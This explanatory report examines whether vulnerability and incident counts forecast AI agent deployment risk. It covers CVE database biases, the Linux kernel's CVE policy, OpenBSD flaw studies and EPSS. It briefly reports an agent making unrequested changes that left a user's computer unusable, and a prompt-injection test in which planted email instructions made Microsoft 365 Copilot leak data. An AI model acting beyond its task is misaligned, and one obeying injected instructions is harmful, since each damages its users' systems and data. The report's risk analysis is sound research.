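# Vulnerability and Incident Counts as Leading Indicators of AI Agent Deployment Risk

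## What the counts record and what a leading indicator has to do

A vulnerability count is the number of known flaws in software, and an incident count is the number of events in which a computer system did harm or came close to it. Both counts now include AI agents, and both have grown fast. People deciding whether to deploy agents often read this growth as a warning. They may be right, but the counts also grow when more people use agents and when more people or machines look for flaws, and a total does not separate these causes. The decision depends on agent deployment risk, which is the expected harm from agents in use over a stated period, such as the coming year.

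### Agents and the ways they do harm

An AI agent is an AI system that takes actions through software tools, over several steps, with limited human direction. For example, while a chatbot answers a question about flights, an agent can open the airline's website, pick a flight and pay for it. NIST's *Request for Information Regarding Security Considerations for Artificial Intelligence Agents* (2026), a notice from the US standards institute, describes agents as usually consisting of at least one generative AI model and "scaffolding", the surrounding software that gives the model tools.

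Deploying such a system can cause harm by three routes. One is that attackers can exploit flaws in its software, such as a missing password check or a memory error, as they would in any other program, even if the model works correctly.

Attackers can also steer the agent through prompt injection, in which they plant instructions in a web page, document or message and the agent follows them as though they came from the user. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, 2025) gives the example of security testers who emailed malicious instructions to Microsoft 365 Copilot, an office assistant, and extracted sensitive data without the user's knowledge.

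An agent can also do damage with no attacker involved. In another case that Ezell and colleagues cite, an agent with remote command-line access to a user's machine made changes nobody had asked for and left the computer unusable.

These routes are recorded differently. A software flaw has a location, a list of affected versions and usually a fix, so it fits well in a flaw database. When an agent misjudges its task, there is no such flaw to file, and the event will appear in an incident catalogue if it is recorded at all. Prompt injection is harder to classify because it can be treated as a defect of a particular product or as a general weakness of language models that no single patch removes. A surge in filed flaws is therefore evidence mainly about the first route, software flaws. Most respondents to NIST's notice thought older security practices were still relevant to agents but needed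 adapting, according to *Summary Analysis of Responses to the Request for Information* (Riggs, Hamin and colleagues, 2026).

### One flaw, from discovery to the list of attacked software

The Hacker News' *Critical Langflow Flaw* (2026) describes a serious vulnerability in Langflow, an open-source tool for building agents. The security researcher Aviral Srivastava reported it on 26 February 2026. Langflow lets its users publish workflows that visitors can run without logging in. The web address that served these public workflows also accepted optional data from the visitor. Langflow ran any Python code in that data without restrictions, so an attacker could take over the server with a single web request.

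The project published an advisory through GitHub, the code-hosting site, on 17 March. A GitHub advisory may or may not also receive a CVE number, which marks an entry in the main public list of known software flaws. This one did. GitHub is itself a CNA, an organisation with authority to assign such numbers, and according to the vulnerability database GCVE (2026) it reserved CVE-2026-33017 on the day of the advisory and published the entry on 20 March. GitHub scored the flaw 9.3 on CVSS, a scale of severity from 0 to 10, while the US National Vulnerability Database, using an older version of the scale, gave it 9.8. Neither figure is a forecast. CVSS rates how easy an attack would be and how much it would damage, and leaves open whether anyone will try. (A separate model, EPSS, estimates the chance of exploitation within 30 days.)

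Attackers tried to exploit this flaw within 20 hours of the advisory. SC Media reported that the security firm Sysdig, which runs decoy servers called honeypots to attract attackers, recorded automated scanning for the flaw on 18 March at 16:04 UTC. No public attack code existed yet, and the attackers had worked from the advisory's description. On 25 March the US cybersecurity agency CISA added the flaw to its KEV list, a list of flaws known to have been used in real attacks (the firm VulnCheck keeps another), and gave federal agencies until 8 April to fix it.

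Entries like this one leave out information that matters when they are added up. The field for how the flaw was found contains only "unknown", so the entry doesn't show the discovery effort, meaning the human and machine work that went into looking. It also doesn't give the number of servers running Langflow, and the flaw would count as one CVE whether there were fifty or five million. One entry doesn't always correspond to one mistake, either. An earlier Langflow flaw, CVE-2025-3248, reached the same unsafe code-running call through a different web address, and the two have separate numbers.

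### One incident, from event to catalogue

The case of the agent that disabled its user's computer became public in a different way, through a 2024 social media post by Buck Shlegeris, an AI safety researcher, which Ezell and colleagues cite. Without the post, the event would probably have left no public trace, as is usual for small accidents. Somebody has to notice the damage, connect it with an AI system and tell others. Even large companies rely heavily on people to notice incidents. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues, 2026) cites a study of generative AI cloud services in which humans, not automated monitors, reported 38.3% of incidents.

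A news story usually comes next. Incident catalogues are public databases of harmful or nearly harmful events involving AI, and most draw on the press. The OECD runs a monitor that searches news media for reports of AI harm. The AI Incident Database also takes submissions from the public, and encourages them with a leaderboard of submitters.

The event must then fit a definition. The AI Incident Database accepts an alleged harm or near harm to people, property or the environment in which an AI system is implicated. The OECD requires actual harm of certain kinds, and calls an event that could plausibly lead to such harm a "hazard". A wrecked computer looks like harm to property under either definition. Testers carried out the Copilot attack, so it is arguably a near harm under the AI Incident Database's definition and only a hazard under the OECD's.

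Even an accepted event may not become exactly one entry. Sidhu and colleagues list whether a recurring failure should count once or many times as an open problem. Ezell and colleagues point out that entries also rarely include the agent's activity logs or written reasoning, because catalogues rely on public and voluntary information. Without those records, it can be hard to tell whether an attacker steered the agent or the agent made a mistake on its own.

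### Taking a count apart

Raw incident counts, as Mengesha, Owen and colleagues (2026), in *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring*, argue, run together at least three separate quantities. One can write them as a product:

**recorded count = exposure × harms per unit of exposure × reporting propensity**

Exposure is the amount of opportunity for harm, measured in units such as miles driven, tasks run, or servers online. Reporting propensity is the chance that a harm, once it happens, is found and recorded.

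Suppose companies run 10,000 agents in one year, every hundred agents cause two harmful events, and one event in ten is recorded in a catalogue. There are 200 events and 20 entries. The next year, companies run 20,000 equally reliable agents, which cause 400 events. Journalists have also taken an interest, and the share of events recorded rises from 10% to 15%, which produces 60 entries. The yearly count has tripled even though the rate of harm per agent is the same.

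The growth factors multiply: 2 × 1 × 1.5 = 3. On a logarithmic scale, where such factors add, deployment accounts for 63% of the rise and better detection for the other 37%. Total harm doubled, which should worry an insurer who covers all the agents. A firm deciding whether to install one more agent has no new reason to hesitate, because each agent is as dangerous as before. The catalogue alone can't distinguish this situation from one in which deployment and detection stayed constant while agents became three times as dangerous, since the count would triple in both. Telling them apart requires measuring exposure and reporting separately, which is difficult but not hopeless.

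Mengesha and colleagues attempt this for a real case, though it involves chatbots rather than agents. They consider conversations in which US users sought support over suicidal thoughts or self-harm, and ask in how many of them a chatbot encouraged those thoughts or failed to discourage them. Different rows of their results for two successive years give very different impressions.

| Measure | 2024 | 2025 | Change |
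|---|---|---|---|
| Matching entries, OECD monitor | 8 | 77 | × 9.6 |
| Matching entries, AI Incident Database | 2 | 12 | × 6 |
| Individual cases in the OECD monitor, without duplicates and composite stories | 1 | 3 | × 3 |
| Estimated conversations at risk (exposure) | 4 million | 12 million | × 3 |
| Estimated harmful conversations | 2.4 million | 4 million | × 1.7 |
| Harmful conversations per conversation at risk | 0.60 | 0.33 | × 0.55 |

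Catalogue entries rose six- to tenfold while the estimated harm per conversation fell by almost half. The estimate in the bottom row is open to doubt, however, because Mengesha and colleagues had no direct count of harmful conversations. They multiplied estimated use by the share of bad responses in OpenAI's published tests of its own models, and assumed that other companies' chatbots behaved the same way. The improvement is therefore in effect OpenAI's figure applied to the whole industry. When they allowed for rough errors in their estimates, the combination of rising exposure and falling harm per exposure received a weight of 58.6%, and 31.6% went to no classification. The gap between the catalogue rows and the rest is harder to dismiss. Two of the twelve entries in the AI Incident Database for 2025 were composite reports, each covering a great many conversations, while 77 entries in the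 OECD monitor reduced to three individual cases.

Software flaws do not fit the formula as it stands, because copying a program creates no new flaws. The number of undiscovered flaws grows with the amount of distinct software, while the harm grows with the number of installations. For example, a hundred obscure agent tools might have five CVEs and fifty installations each, for a total of 500 CVEs and 5,000 installations, while one popular tool has five CVEs and runs on a million machines. Another hundred obscure tools like these would raise the count by 500 and leave the world hardly less safe. If the popular tool spread to a second million machines, the opportunity for harm would nearly double, but the count might not change at all.

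Dividing flaws by installations does not make the comparison valid, because the quotient falls whenever a program spreads, even if every copy is as easy to attack as before. The flaw count is better written as distinct software × flaws per unit of software × the share of flaws that someone finds and files. Installations enter directly only when estimating harm, though popularity affects the count indirectly because a widely used program attracts more searchers. Vulnerability databases also have other biases that come from who searches and what they choose to report.

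### Leading, coincident and lagging indicators

The term "leading indicator" is common in industrial safety, but it comes from economics. In the late summer of 1937, with the US economy falling back into recession, Treasury Secretary Henry Morgenthau asked the National Bureau of Economic Research which statistics would best indicate when the slump would end. Wesley Mitchell and Arthur Burns produced a list in six weeks, and the bureau published it in May 1938. *The Forty-second Anniversary of the Leading Indicators* (Moore, 1983) describes this history and the classification that grew out of it. Leading indicators, such as new orders and the length of the factory working week, tend to turn before the economy does. Coincident indicators, such as employment, turn with it. Lagging indicators, such as the interest rates banks charge businesses, turn after it.

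Moore insisted that an indicator can be trusted only if it holds up on data that played no part in choosing it. He took a list he had drawn up from records ending in 1938 and checked it against the twelve turning points between 1948 and 1975. At peaks, 89% of the timing comparisons for the leading group were leads, up from 80% in the older data. At troughs, the figure was 71%, down from 81%. The average lead was a year at peaks and about two months at troughs. He also looked for turns that an indicator missed, and recognised the problem of false signals, where an indicator turns but the economy does not.

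Safety engineers borrowed the terms "leading" and "lagging" from economics, but the terms fit safety poorly. Economists can find an economy's turning point in a series of numbers. Mazri (2024) observes in *Neither Leading Nor Lagging* that specialists disagree about the equivalent in a chemical plant, which might be an accident, a weakened safety barrier or a change in how the organisation works. In *Thinking about process safety indicators*, Hopkins (2009) examined two influential documents, including the Baker report on the 2005 explosion at BP's Texas City refinery, and found that neither used the terms consistently. He thought the labels mattered little compared with whether an indicator measured the right hazard and whether the events it counted were frequent enough to form a rate.

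Texas City had failed on the first point. Before the explosion, its recorded injury rate was a third of the industry average, but that rate reflected falls, trips and similar accidents. Escapes of material from the plant's pipes and vessels, the kind of event that precedes an explosion, had risen from 399 to 607 in two years. Hopkins advised counting the harm itself where it is common, and otherwise moving back along the chain of causes only as far as necessary to find something countable. That explains the appeal of flaw counts for agents, since a single company may go years without a serious agent accident, while flaws are plentiful.

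The expected connection between leading and lagging measures in process safety is plausible, but when Swuste, van Nunen and colleagues (2019) reviewed the literature in *Process Safety Indicators, How Solid Is the Concept?*, they found that nobody had yet demonstrated it. Mazri similarly criticizes the familiar pyramid model, in which many small incidents underlie a few disasters. The model came from workplace injuries, and no one has proved that it holds for major industrial accidents.

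### Four tests for a count

For AI agents, then, a leading indicator is a measure that moves before the harm does and improves a forecast of it. Any count that someone offers as an early warning can face the same four questions:

1. Does it move before the harm?
2. Does it forecast harm better than growth in deployment alone?
3. Does it hold steady when discovery effort changes?
4. Does it resist gaming?

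Whether the record of a flaw precedes attacks on it depends on which date one uses. Srivastava's private report of the Langflow flaw came nearly three weeks before the first observed attack, and the public advisory came less than a day before it. The CVE entry appeared about 37 hours after the attack, and the KEV listing a week after it. A chart of monthly CVE publications would therefore have shown this flaw only after the attack. One case does not establish how the whole series behaves, but it shows that evidence is needed before treating CVE counts as a leading indicator.

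On the second question, the count has to improve on a forecast based on deployment growth, because more agents will generally mean more harm even if nothing else changes. A fair test would forecast next quarter's harm from the number of agents in use, then add the count and check whether the error shrinks on data not used to fit the forecast. The count fails in the invented example because harm doubled along with deployment, while extrapolating from the catalogue would have predicted that harm would triple.

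One can answer the third question by looking for times when searching increased for reasons unrelated to the software, such as when a company opens a bug bounty (a programme that pays outsiders for reporting valid flaws) or a new AI model makes old code easier to scan. These events don't themselves change the flaws in the code, so an indicator that jumps in response is measuring the search. Discovery can also alter the risk, because a repair lowers it and an advisory may raise it for a while, as Langflow's did when attackers used the text as a guide. A good indicator may reflect those effects, but it should not rise merely because more people looked.

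Hopkins warned that when pay or reputation depends on an indicator, people have an incentive to manage the indicator instead of the hazard, and that they can do this without lying. For example, a manager can train more workers by shortening the course. Counts of failures are harder to manipulate without lying, but a narrow definition can still make them look better. In 2004, BP paid the whole Texas City workforce an extra bonus for its improved injury rate, even though three people had died at the site that year, because the official rate excluded deaths. Incentives can push counts of software flaws down or up. A vendor looks better if it fixes a flaw without requesting a CVE number, while a researcher who wants credit does better by splitting one flaw into several reports.

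## How software vulnerability counts were used and misused before AI agents

Incentives like these distorted vulnerability counts long before anyone counted flaws in AI agents. Steve Christey worked at MITRE, which runs the CVE list, and Brian Martin worked on another vulnerability database, OSVDB. In *Buying Into the Bias*, a talk at the Black Hat security conference, Christey and Martin (2013) complained that journalists, academics and vendors used database totals to show trends or compare products, rarely published their methods, and produced figures that companies then used to justify security spending.

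### Four biases in a vulnerability database

Christey and Martin start with the steps by which a flaw reaches a database. A researcher picks a program and looks for the kinds of flaw that their tools and skills can find, then decides whether to tell the vendor and whether to tell the public. A public report may be vague, wrong or a duplicate, and it may be in a language that the database's staff do not read. The staff can't watch every source, and they leave out reports that fail their criteria. Christey and Martin sort the distortions in this process into four biases.

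Vulnerability counts are subject to selection bias because they depend on which software and which kinds of flaw people examine. In August 2008, reports of symlink flaws rose sharply. A symlink is a file that redirects a program to another file. If a program writes to a temporary file with a guessable name, an attacker can plant a symlink there and make the program overwrite something important. A single researcher with a crude but effective search method caused the whole spike, and programmers were not making the mistake more often. From 2012, two researchers similarly drove up the count for one product, which helped make them two of the most prolific reporters of flaws in the databases. The hundreds of CVEs filed against the agent OpenClaw may also reflect who was searching and how hard.

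Publication bias arises when researchers make only some of their findings public. One prominent researcher had published many flaws in SCADA systems, which control industrial equipment such as pumps and power lines. He then started a business and kept his new findings private to gain an advantage over competitors. Christey and Martin expected articles to compare SCADA totals for 2012 and 2013 without mentioning him, although the count would fall because he had stopped publishing, not because the systems had fewer flaws.

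A fall in a whole database's count can mislead in the same way. *Measuring vs. Modeling* (Geer and Roytman, 2013) quotes a 2011 Concordia University paper which found that the frequency of vulnerabilities fell 28% between 2007 and 2010. Geer and Roytman object that CVE began as an index for checking which flaws a security tool covers, and that a company with limited resources compiles it. The drop could reflect safer software, fewer people looking for flaws or a backlog at the database.

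One vulnerability database may give ten related flaws a single number while another gives them ten separate numbers, a problem that Christey and Martin named abstraction bias. Shi, Zou and colleagues encountered it in *Does OpenBSD and Firefox's Security Improve with Time?* when they collected flaws in the Firefox browser and the security-focused operating system OpenBSD. Of 263 OpenBSD flaws, 136 had no CVE number, while 175 of Firefox's CVE numbers each covered several flaws. Firefox had 4.3 times as many CVE numbers as OpenBSD (809 to 186), but 6.2 times as many flaws by the projects' own records (1,630 to 263).

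Measurement bias covers errors in judging a flaw, including whether it is a flaw at all. When a report gives too little detail to judge its severity, analysts often score it for the worst possible outcome, so badly written reports push average severity up. Such scores can carry official weight. US federal guidance for scanning cloud services requires the CVSS base score as the original risk rating, even though the CVSS standard tells organisations to adjust scores to their own systems. (EPSS, which forecasts attacks, came later and answers a different question.)

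### The Linux kernel begins to number its own flaws

A policy change can alter a vulnerability count more than any one researcher can. For years, developers of the kernel, the core of the Linux operating system, mostly avoided CVE numbers, and outside organisations assigned them to kernel flaws. On 13 February 2024, the project became a CVE Numbering Authority (CNA) and took over this work. *Linux Kernel Recency Matters, CVE Severity Doesn't, and History Fades* (Przymus, Weiner and colleagues, 2026) reports that the project then issued about ten times as many CVEs as those organisations had. *New CVE entries this week* (Ichikawa, 2024) listed 7 new kernel CVEs in the week of the change. Heise's *Linux* later gave a rate of about 55 a week, citing a talk by Greg Kroah-Hartman, one of the developers who assign the numbers.

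The Linux kernel project's *CVEs*, which documents the new process, explains that almost any kernel bug might help an attacker because the kernel sits so deep in a computer. Often nobody can tell, when a bug is fixed, whether it could be exploited, so the team issues a CVE number when in doubt. It issues numbers automatically only after a fix exists, so the list is in effect a list of fixes. Because any one machine uses only a small part of the kernel's code, the project warns users that many of its CVEs will not concern them.

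The kernel CVE team's documentation says that it assigns numbers to "any bugfix that they identify", which alarmed people who had to review the results. Jones (2024), a member of the team, replied in *How kernel CVE numbers are assigned* that this meant any fix relevant to security. Three developers read every change to the stable kernel. A change received a CVE number if all three voted for it, and a second review if two did. Between versions 6.7.1 and 6.8.9, the team issued 863 numbers for 16,514 changes, about 5%, and withdrew 65 numbers after outsiders objected. Jones added that the old count had been too low, and that many companies maintaining their own copies of the kernel had missed hundreds of fixes that affected security because they applied only those with CVE numbers.

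The jericho.blog post *The Linux CNA* (2024) sided with several well-known security researchers who had warned about the effect on the CVE system as a whole. Even if Jones is right that the new count is more complete, kernel totals from before and after February 2024 are not comparable. The threshold for publication fell, and the team deliberately left open whether each bug was exploitable, so publication bias and measurement bias changed at the same time. The tenfold increase in the count therefore does not mean that the kernel's code became ten times worse that month.

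Many of the new numbers were also for old bugs. Kroah-Hartman explained in a May 2024 mailing-list reply, *CVEs issued by the Linux kernel CNA* (Greg KH, 2024), that the team was working through an older database and numbering flaws from earlier years. A later post from his account, gregkh, marked the project's 10,000th CVE with a table of entries by the year developers fixed the bug. Excluding rejected numbers, 4,256 of 9,746 entries (44%) were for bugs fixed between 2019 and 2023. A chart by publication date would show all of them as new flaws from 2024 or later.

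Severity scores do little to help prioritize the flaws on such a list. The project doesn't assign them, because the danger of a bug depends on how someone uses the kernel. Przymus and colleagues found scores from the National Vulnerability Database for 58% of the 6,464 kernel CVEs they studied, and those scores had almost no relation to how quickly developers patched a flaw. The age of the kernel version was a better predictor, and newer versions got fixes sooner. AI-assisted searching later raised the number of CVEs fixed per kernel release from around 500 to nearly 2,000 by the summer of 2026, according to Slashdot's *The Linux Kernel Is Approaching 2,000 CVEs Per Release*.

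### Ranking products by their flaws

Vulnerability database entries list the software they affect, so anyone can count a year's entries for each product and call those with the highest totals the year's most vulnerable. News stories repeat these rankings or compare two rival products. *Stop Using Vulnerability Counts to Measure Software Security*, an opinion article in Communications of the ACM by a researcher who studies the National Vulnerability Database, gives a typical example of such a comparison: Microsoft fixed 30 vulnerabilities, but MacOS had only 12.

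A product's vulnerability count depends on which software is treated as part of the product. Ozment and Schechter's *Milk or Wine*, a study of OpenBSD, counted flaws in the Apache web server because OpenBSD's main code repository includes Apache, but left out the optional third-party programs that users can add. Both choices are reasonable, but different ones could have produced a different total. Rankings also depend on grouping, with Linux ahead of WordPress when CVEs are counted by issuer and behind it when they are counted by platform. The Linux kernel project became the largest issuer of CVEs in 2025, according to *Kroah-Hartman*, a notice on the Linux news site LWN. Yet in the talk that Heise reported, Kroah-Hartman said the website software WordPress had more than 110 CVEs a week, twice the kernel's rate.

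Rankings by total also ignore severity. One product may have twice as many flaws as its rival, most of them trivial. Much of the problem can remain even after careful correction, as a comparison of Firefox and OpenBSD shows. Firefox had about 181 flaws a year and OpenBSD about 12. Shi and colleagues divided the number of flaws by the amount of code and compared the products at the same age, using OpenBSD from 1998 to 2007 and Firefox from 2011 to 2020. For most of the period compared, Firefox still had almost ten times as many flaws per line, and they concluded that it was more vulnerable.

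They also admitted that people may have searched Firefox more heavily for flaws because it has more users. Firefox also has a bug bounty. In the same nine-year comparison, the average Firefox flaw lasted 549 days before a fix and the average OpenBSD flaw 1,227 days. Heavier searching would explain why Firefox had more reported flaws and why they were fixed sooner. Flaws that are easier to find would also explain both, and one would expect such flaws if Firefox really were less secure. Neither raw counts nor counts per line of code can show which explanation is right.

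### A repair as evidence of searching

The article in Communications of the ACM generalizes this difficulty. A database records flaws that somebody found and, usually, fixed. Judging how secure a product is requires knowing how many flaws remain, and the article's author has yet to see a solid way to estimate that. Suppose one product began with 40 flaws and its developers have fixed 30, while another began with 120 and its developers have fixed 12. The first product has the higher count, but it has 10 flaws left, compared with 108 in the second.

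The article describes a choice between two aeroplanes after meeting their mechanics. One mechanic wears a suit, describes a thousand-point checklist and has found no problems. The other arrives late in a stained T-shirt with records of every repair from the past ten years, including how she found each fault and what the team did to prevent another. Most people would rather fly on the second plane. Similarly, a mouse in a trap shows that the house had mice and that the trap works, but an empty trap may only have had the wrong bait.

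This argument shows that a high count is ambiguous, but not that it is reassuring. The second mechanic inspires confidence because her records describe how she searched, but CVE entries such as Langflow's rarely describe the search. The article also goes too far in treating a fixed flaw as gone, because machines that have not installed the update remain open to attack.

Its point about incentives is harder to answer. If managers treat each recorded flaw as a failure, engineers will record fewer. In a workshop on past vulnerabilities, the author asked a professional developer what it would have taken for the team behind Tomcat, a web server, to find a particular flaw themselves. He said someone would have had to set aside their normal tasks, persuade colleagues that the problem was real, and then persuade management to issue a new release. He could not imagine anyone at his own company doing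 this, and a team that did would raise its own vulnerability count.

As an alternative, the article proposes to measure how often a project repeats its mistakes. It calls the measure type recidivism:

**type recidivism = flaws whose type has appeared before in the project ÷ all flaws reported in the project**

The types come from the Common Weakness Enumeration, a standard catalogue with categories such as buffer overflow and cross-site scripting. Similar ratios can track flaws that recur in the same module or come from the same programmer. A project with no reported flaws gets no score, because the formula would divide by zero. A team therefore can't earn a perfect result by not looking for flaws. Two hypothetical projects show how the ratio can reverse a ranking.

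| | Project A | Project B |
|---|---|---|
| Flaws reported | 12 | 5 |
| Different types among them | 9 | 2 |
| Flaws that repeat an earlier type | 3 | 3 |
| Type recidivism | 25% | 60% |

Project A has the higher count, but its flaws are of many kinds, which suggests a broad search and a team that learns from its errors. Project B's team keeps patching the same kind of flaw, perhaps because nobody has reconsidered the design that produces it.

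Type recidivism still depends on discovery effort, though. Suppose a symlink specialist like the one from 2008 examines Project A and reports twelve symlink flaws, a type not previously reported there. The first counts as new and the other eleven as repeats, so the project now has 14 repeats among 24 flaws. Its score rises from 25% to 58%, even though its code and its developers' habits haven't changed.

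Type recidivism also tends to rise as more of a project's flaws are recorded, because fewer types remain that the project has not already had. Shi and colleagues found 14 types among 71 OpenBSD flaws and 41 types among 1,259 Firefox flaws, which gives type recidivism of 80% for OpenBSD and 97% for Firefox. Firefox's flaws would have had to fall into about 250 types to match OpenBSD's score. These figures leave out 192 OpenBSD flaws for which the databases gave no type. The measure is more useful to a team comparing successive, equal-sized batches of its own flaws than to a buyer comparing products.

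### Following one code base to see whether its flaws run out

Ozment and Schechter did try to estimate how many flaws remained, and their 2006 study of OpenBSD is the best case for using counts. The study asked whether software gets better or worse with age. The evidence that finding and fixing flaws gradually depletes them was poor. Rescorla, in *Is finding security holes a good idea?*, had examined four operating systems and could not rule out that people go on finding flaws at a constant rate for years. Only Red Hat 6.2 showed a decline, and that result had confounding factors. If flaws are that plentiful, fixing one hardly reduces an attacker's chance of finding another, and much of the effort to find them does little good.

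Ozment and Schechter suspected that Rescorla's result came from his data, which did not reliably record when each flaw had entered the code. They chose OpenBSD partly because a constant rate even there would suggest the same for less careful projects. Its developers also published every change to the code. The study began with version 2.3, released on 19 May 1998, and covered fifteen versions over seven and a half years. They gathered flaws from OpenBSD's security page and four public databases, and traced each one through the code's history to the version that introduced it.

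This let them separate foundational flaws, which were already present in version 2.3, from newer ones. Nobody can add a foundational flaw later, so each repair leaves fewer to find. An ordinary yearly total combines newly discovered old flaws with newly introduced ones.

Of the 140 flaws, 87 (62%) were foundational, meaning they were already present in version 2.3. The old code did not seem to be worse than the new, because 61% of the lines in the final version had also not changed since version 2.3. People reported 58 foundational flaws in the first half of the period and 28 in the second (covering 86 of the 87). The 95% confidence intervals, 43 to 73 and 18 to 38, did not overlap. A separate test of the time between reports also found a decline in the rate of reports, which was statistically significant by the end of the sixth year.

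They then tried seven mathematical models from reliability engineering, which predicts how often a product will fail as engineers remove its faults. One of them, Musa's logarithmic model, fitted the data and predicted the time to the next report acceptably well. In this model, the expected rate fell from 0.051 reports a day to 0.024, or from one every 20 days to one every 42. By its estimate, people had found 67.6% of the foundational flaws, which would leave about 40. Progress was still slow, as half of the foundational flaws reported during the study took at least 2.6 years to find.

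The study compares OpenBSD only with itself, so code size and product boundaries matter much less than they do in a product ranking. Ozment and Schechter started at version 2.3 partly because OpenBSD's developers had fixed many flaws before version 2.2 without reporting them, and including those years would have introduced publication bias. To limit abstraction bias, they merged closely related flaws found within a few days of each other. They did not use severity scores because they had no unbiased way to judge severity.

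Outside projects sometimes released one patch for several secret flaws, and Ozment and Schechter had to count each such patch as one flaw. They acknowledged that this merging could make OpenBSD's flaws appear to run out faster than they did.

### The missing measure of effort

A larger problem is that the study did not measure discovery effort. If researchers kept searching just as hard, a fall from 58 reports to 28 means the remaining flaws had become scarcer or harder to find. If they lost interest in OpenBSD's old code and put in half the effort, reports could have fallen just as much with nearly as many flaws left as before. If effort grew, the study understates the improvement. Ozment and Schechter said they would need to adjust for the number of searchers, their time and their skill, and that vulnerability reports contain none of this information.

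Their own data give a reason to doubt that attention was evenly spread. Version 2.4 had more reported flaws per line of new code than any other version, about four times the rate for the original code. It introduced the encryption library OpenSSL and a program for exchanging encryption keys. Ozment and Schechter suggested that security software attracts people who hunt for vulnerabilities. The same people may have spent less time on older parts of the system.

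Neuhaus and Plattner (2012), in *Software Security Economics*, offer indirect evidence from other projects. In Tomcat and in Mozilla, the project behind Firefox, the number of people who committed security fixes rose and fell in proportion to the number of fixes. More people may find more flaws, in which case a falling count of flaws may only show that people have left. Equally, projects may assign more programmers when more flaws are reported. The people who write fixes are often not the people who find the flaws, so their number is a rough guide to the effort spent on searching.

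In his doctoral thesis, *Vulnerability Discovery & Software Security*, Ozment (2007) returned to OpenBSD and tested whether people found flaws independently of one another, as the discovery models assume. For some types of flaw they did not, probably because one discovery often leads to the next. He therefore declined to apply such a model to his new data, which weakens the earlier estimate that 67.6% of the foundational flaws had been found. He again found evidence that the rate of reports was declining, a result that does not depend on the model. He also accepted that a changing number of searchers could distort this kind of analysis, and suggested auctions for flaws as another approach, since the price would indicate how hard a flaw is to find.

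Shi and colleagues later extended the record to 2020. The density of known flaws fell in almost every release of OpenBSD, although newly written code showed no clear improvement. Some of that fall would be expected regardless of code quality, because people had two decades to find flaws in the 1998 release and only months for the last one. A tenth of OpenBSD's flaws took more than 7.3 years to fix. Shi and colleagues acknowledged that the newest releases may contain more flaws than their figures show, and they had no measure of effort either.

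OpenBSD's record therefore supports a modest use of counts, which is to follow the same code for years under a constant definition and check whether reports of its old flaws become rarer. Most agent software is too new and changes too quickly for this. OpenBSD also had no sudden change in flaw-finding tools as large as the one AI brought to the Linux kernel in 2026. To tell whether an agent's flaws were running out, a study would have to directly measure the effort spent looking for them, for example by recording the hours people worked and the number of automated scans they ran.

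## EPSS and the shift from counting flaws to forecasting attacks

Even a perfect estimate of how many flaws remain in a program would not show which ones attackers will use. Security teams need to know this because they can't fix everything. *Enhancing Vulnerability Prioritization* (Jacobs, Romanosky and colleagues, 2023) cites research finding that companies fix about 15.5% of their open flaws in an average month. For years, teams usually fixed the flaws with the highest CVSS scores first.

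### Severity scores as a guide to attacks

Allodi and Massacci (2013), in *My Software has a Vulnerability, should I Worry?*, tested how well CVSS scores predict attacks. They compared the 49,599 flaws then in the US National Vulnerability Database with the attacks that the security firm Symantec had detected, which involved only 1,277 flaws, or about 2.6%. Flagging every flaw with a CVSS score of 6 or more would have caught 79% of the attacked flaws, but also more than half of the flaws with no recorded attack. They estimated that patching by CVSS score alone would reduce risk by about 3%. Presence in the ready-made attack kits on the black market was a much better predictor. About three-quarters of the 114 flaws they found in these kits also appeared in Symantec's records.

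Estimates of the share of flaws that are attacked have varied ever since. An early report, Kenna Security's *Prioritization to Prediction*, put it at 2%. Jacobs, Romanosky and colleagues (2020), in *Improving vulnerability remediation through better exploit prediction*, found attacks on 4,183 of about 76,000 CVEs from 2009 to 2018, or 5.5%, while earlier work had found 1.4%. They had data from a firm that monitored more than 100,000 corporate networks, so the higher figure may reflect better detection. Their 2023 paper found 6.4%. In a column for the computing association USENIX, Dan Geer (2019) set out a chain of fractions leading from lines of code to known attacks. The last was the share of attacks that anyone ever learns about, which he set at half for lack of evidence. In the first half of 2026, only 1.3% of AI-discovered flaws had confirmed attacks, according to Joos (2026) in *AI finds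 plenty of security flaws*.

### How EPSS makes a forecast

The Exploit Prediction Scoring System (EPSS) grew out of this research. A group at FIRST, an international forum of security incident teams, oversees it and publishes a score for every CVE each day. The score is the probability that sensors will record at least one attempt to exploit the flaw in the next 30 days. An attempt counts even if it fails or the target doesn't have the flaw.

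In their 2023 paper, Jacobs and colleagues describe building version 3 of EPSS from 1,477 inputs for each flaw, including its age, vendor, type of weakness, CVSS score components and phrases such as "remote attacker" in its description. Other inputs recorded what people had done since the flaw's discovery: whether anyone had published attack code, whether common scanning tools could detect the flaw, how often Twitter users mentioned it and how many references its CVE entry had.

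The model also needed examples of real attacks, which came from Fortinet, AlienVault, Shadowserver and GreyNoise, four organisations that run honeypots and intrusion detection systems around the world. Most of these systems compare network traffic with signatures, which are patterns analysts write to recognise known attacks. Each match shows that somebody tried to exploit a particular flaw on a particular day. From July 2016 to December 2022, the sensors recorded 6.4 million such combinations of flaw and day, covering 12,243 flaws.

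Jacobs and colleagues trained the model on a year of this data, ending in October 2022. The model is a series of decision trees, each reducing the errors left by the ones before it. They then scored every flaw as it stood on 1 December 2022 and compared the scores with the attacks recorded over the next 30 days. Moore had also tested his economic indicators on fresh data.

Once the model is running, its daily scores change when information about a flaw changes. *Ties at the Top* (Martinuz and Ceravolo, 2026) gives the example of CVE-2025-68613, which had a score of 3.5% a week after publication and 64% at 30 days. CISA added it to the KEV list more than seven weeks later. FIRST's *Frequently Asked Questions* gives two reasons why recent attacks do not feed directly into the daily score. Publishing scores that moved with each attack would give away data that the sensor companies sell. The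 model would also learn to treat flaws without a recorded attack as safe, even though the sensors might have missed an attack. FIRST therefore tells users who have direct evidence of an attack to rely on that evidence instead of the score.

The design of EPSS has changed considerably since *Exploit Prediction Scoring System (EPSS)* (Jacobs, Romanosky and colleagues, 2019) proposed a model simple enough to run in a spreadsheet.

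| Version | Released | Forecast period | Main features |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2021 | First 12 months after disclosure | 16 inputs and a simple statistical formula |
| 2 | February 2022 | Next 30 days | 1,164 inputs, machine learning, daily updates |
| 3 | March 2023 | Next 30 days | 1,477 inputs, more sources of attack data |
| 4 | March 2025 | Next 30 days | Adds malware activity and detections on individual computers |
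| 5 | June 2026 | Next 30 days | Better recognition of attack code, refined probabilities |

Empirical Security, which trains the model, compares the last two versions in *EPSS V5 Is Here*, using data from 4 May 2026. Version 4 scored 0.514 and version 5 scored 0.633, on a scale where random guessing would score about 0.025 and a perfect ranking would score 1.

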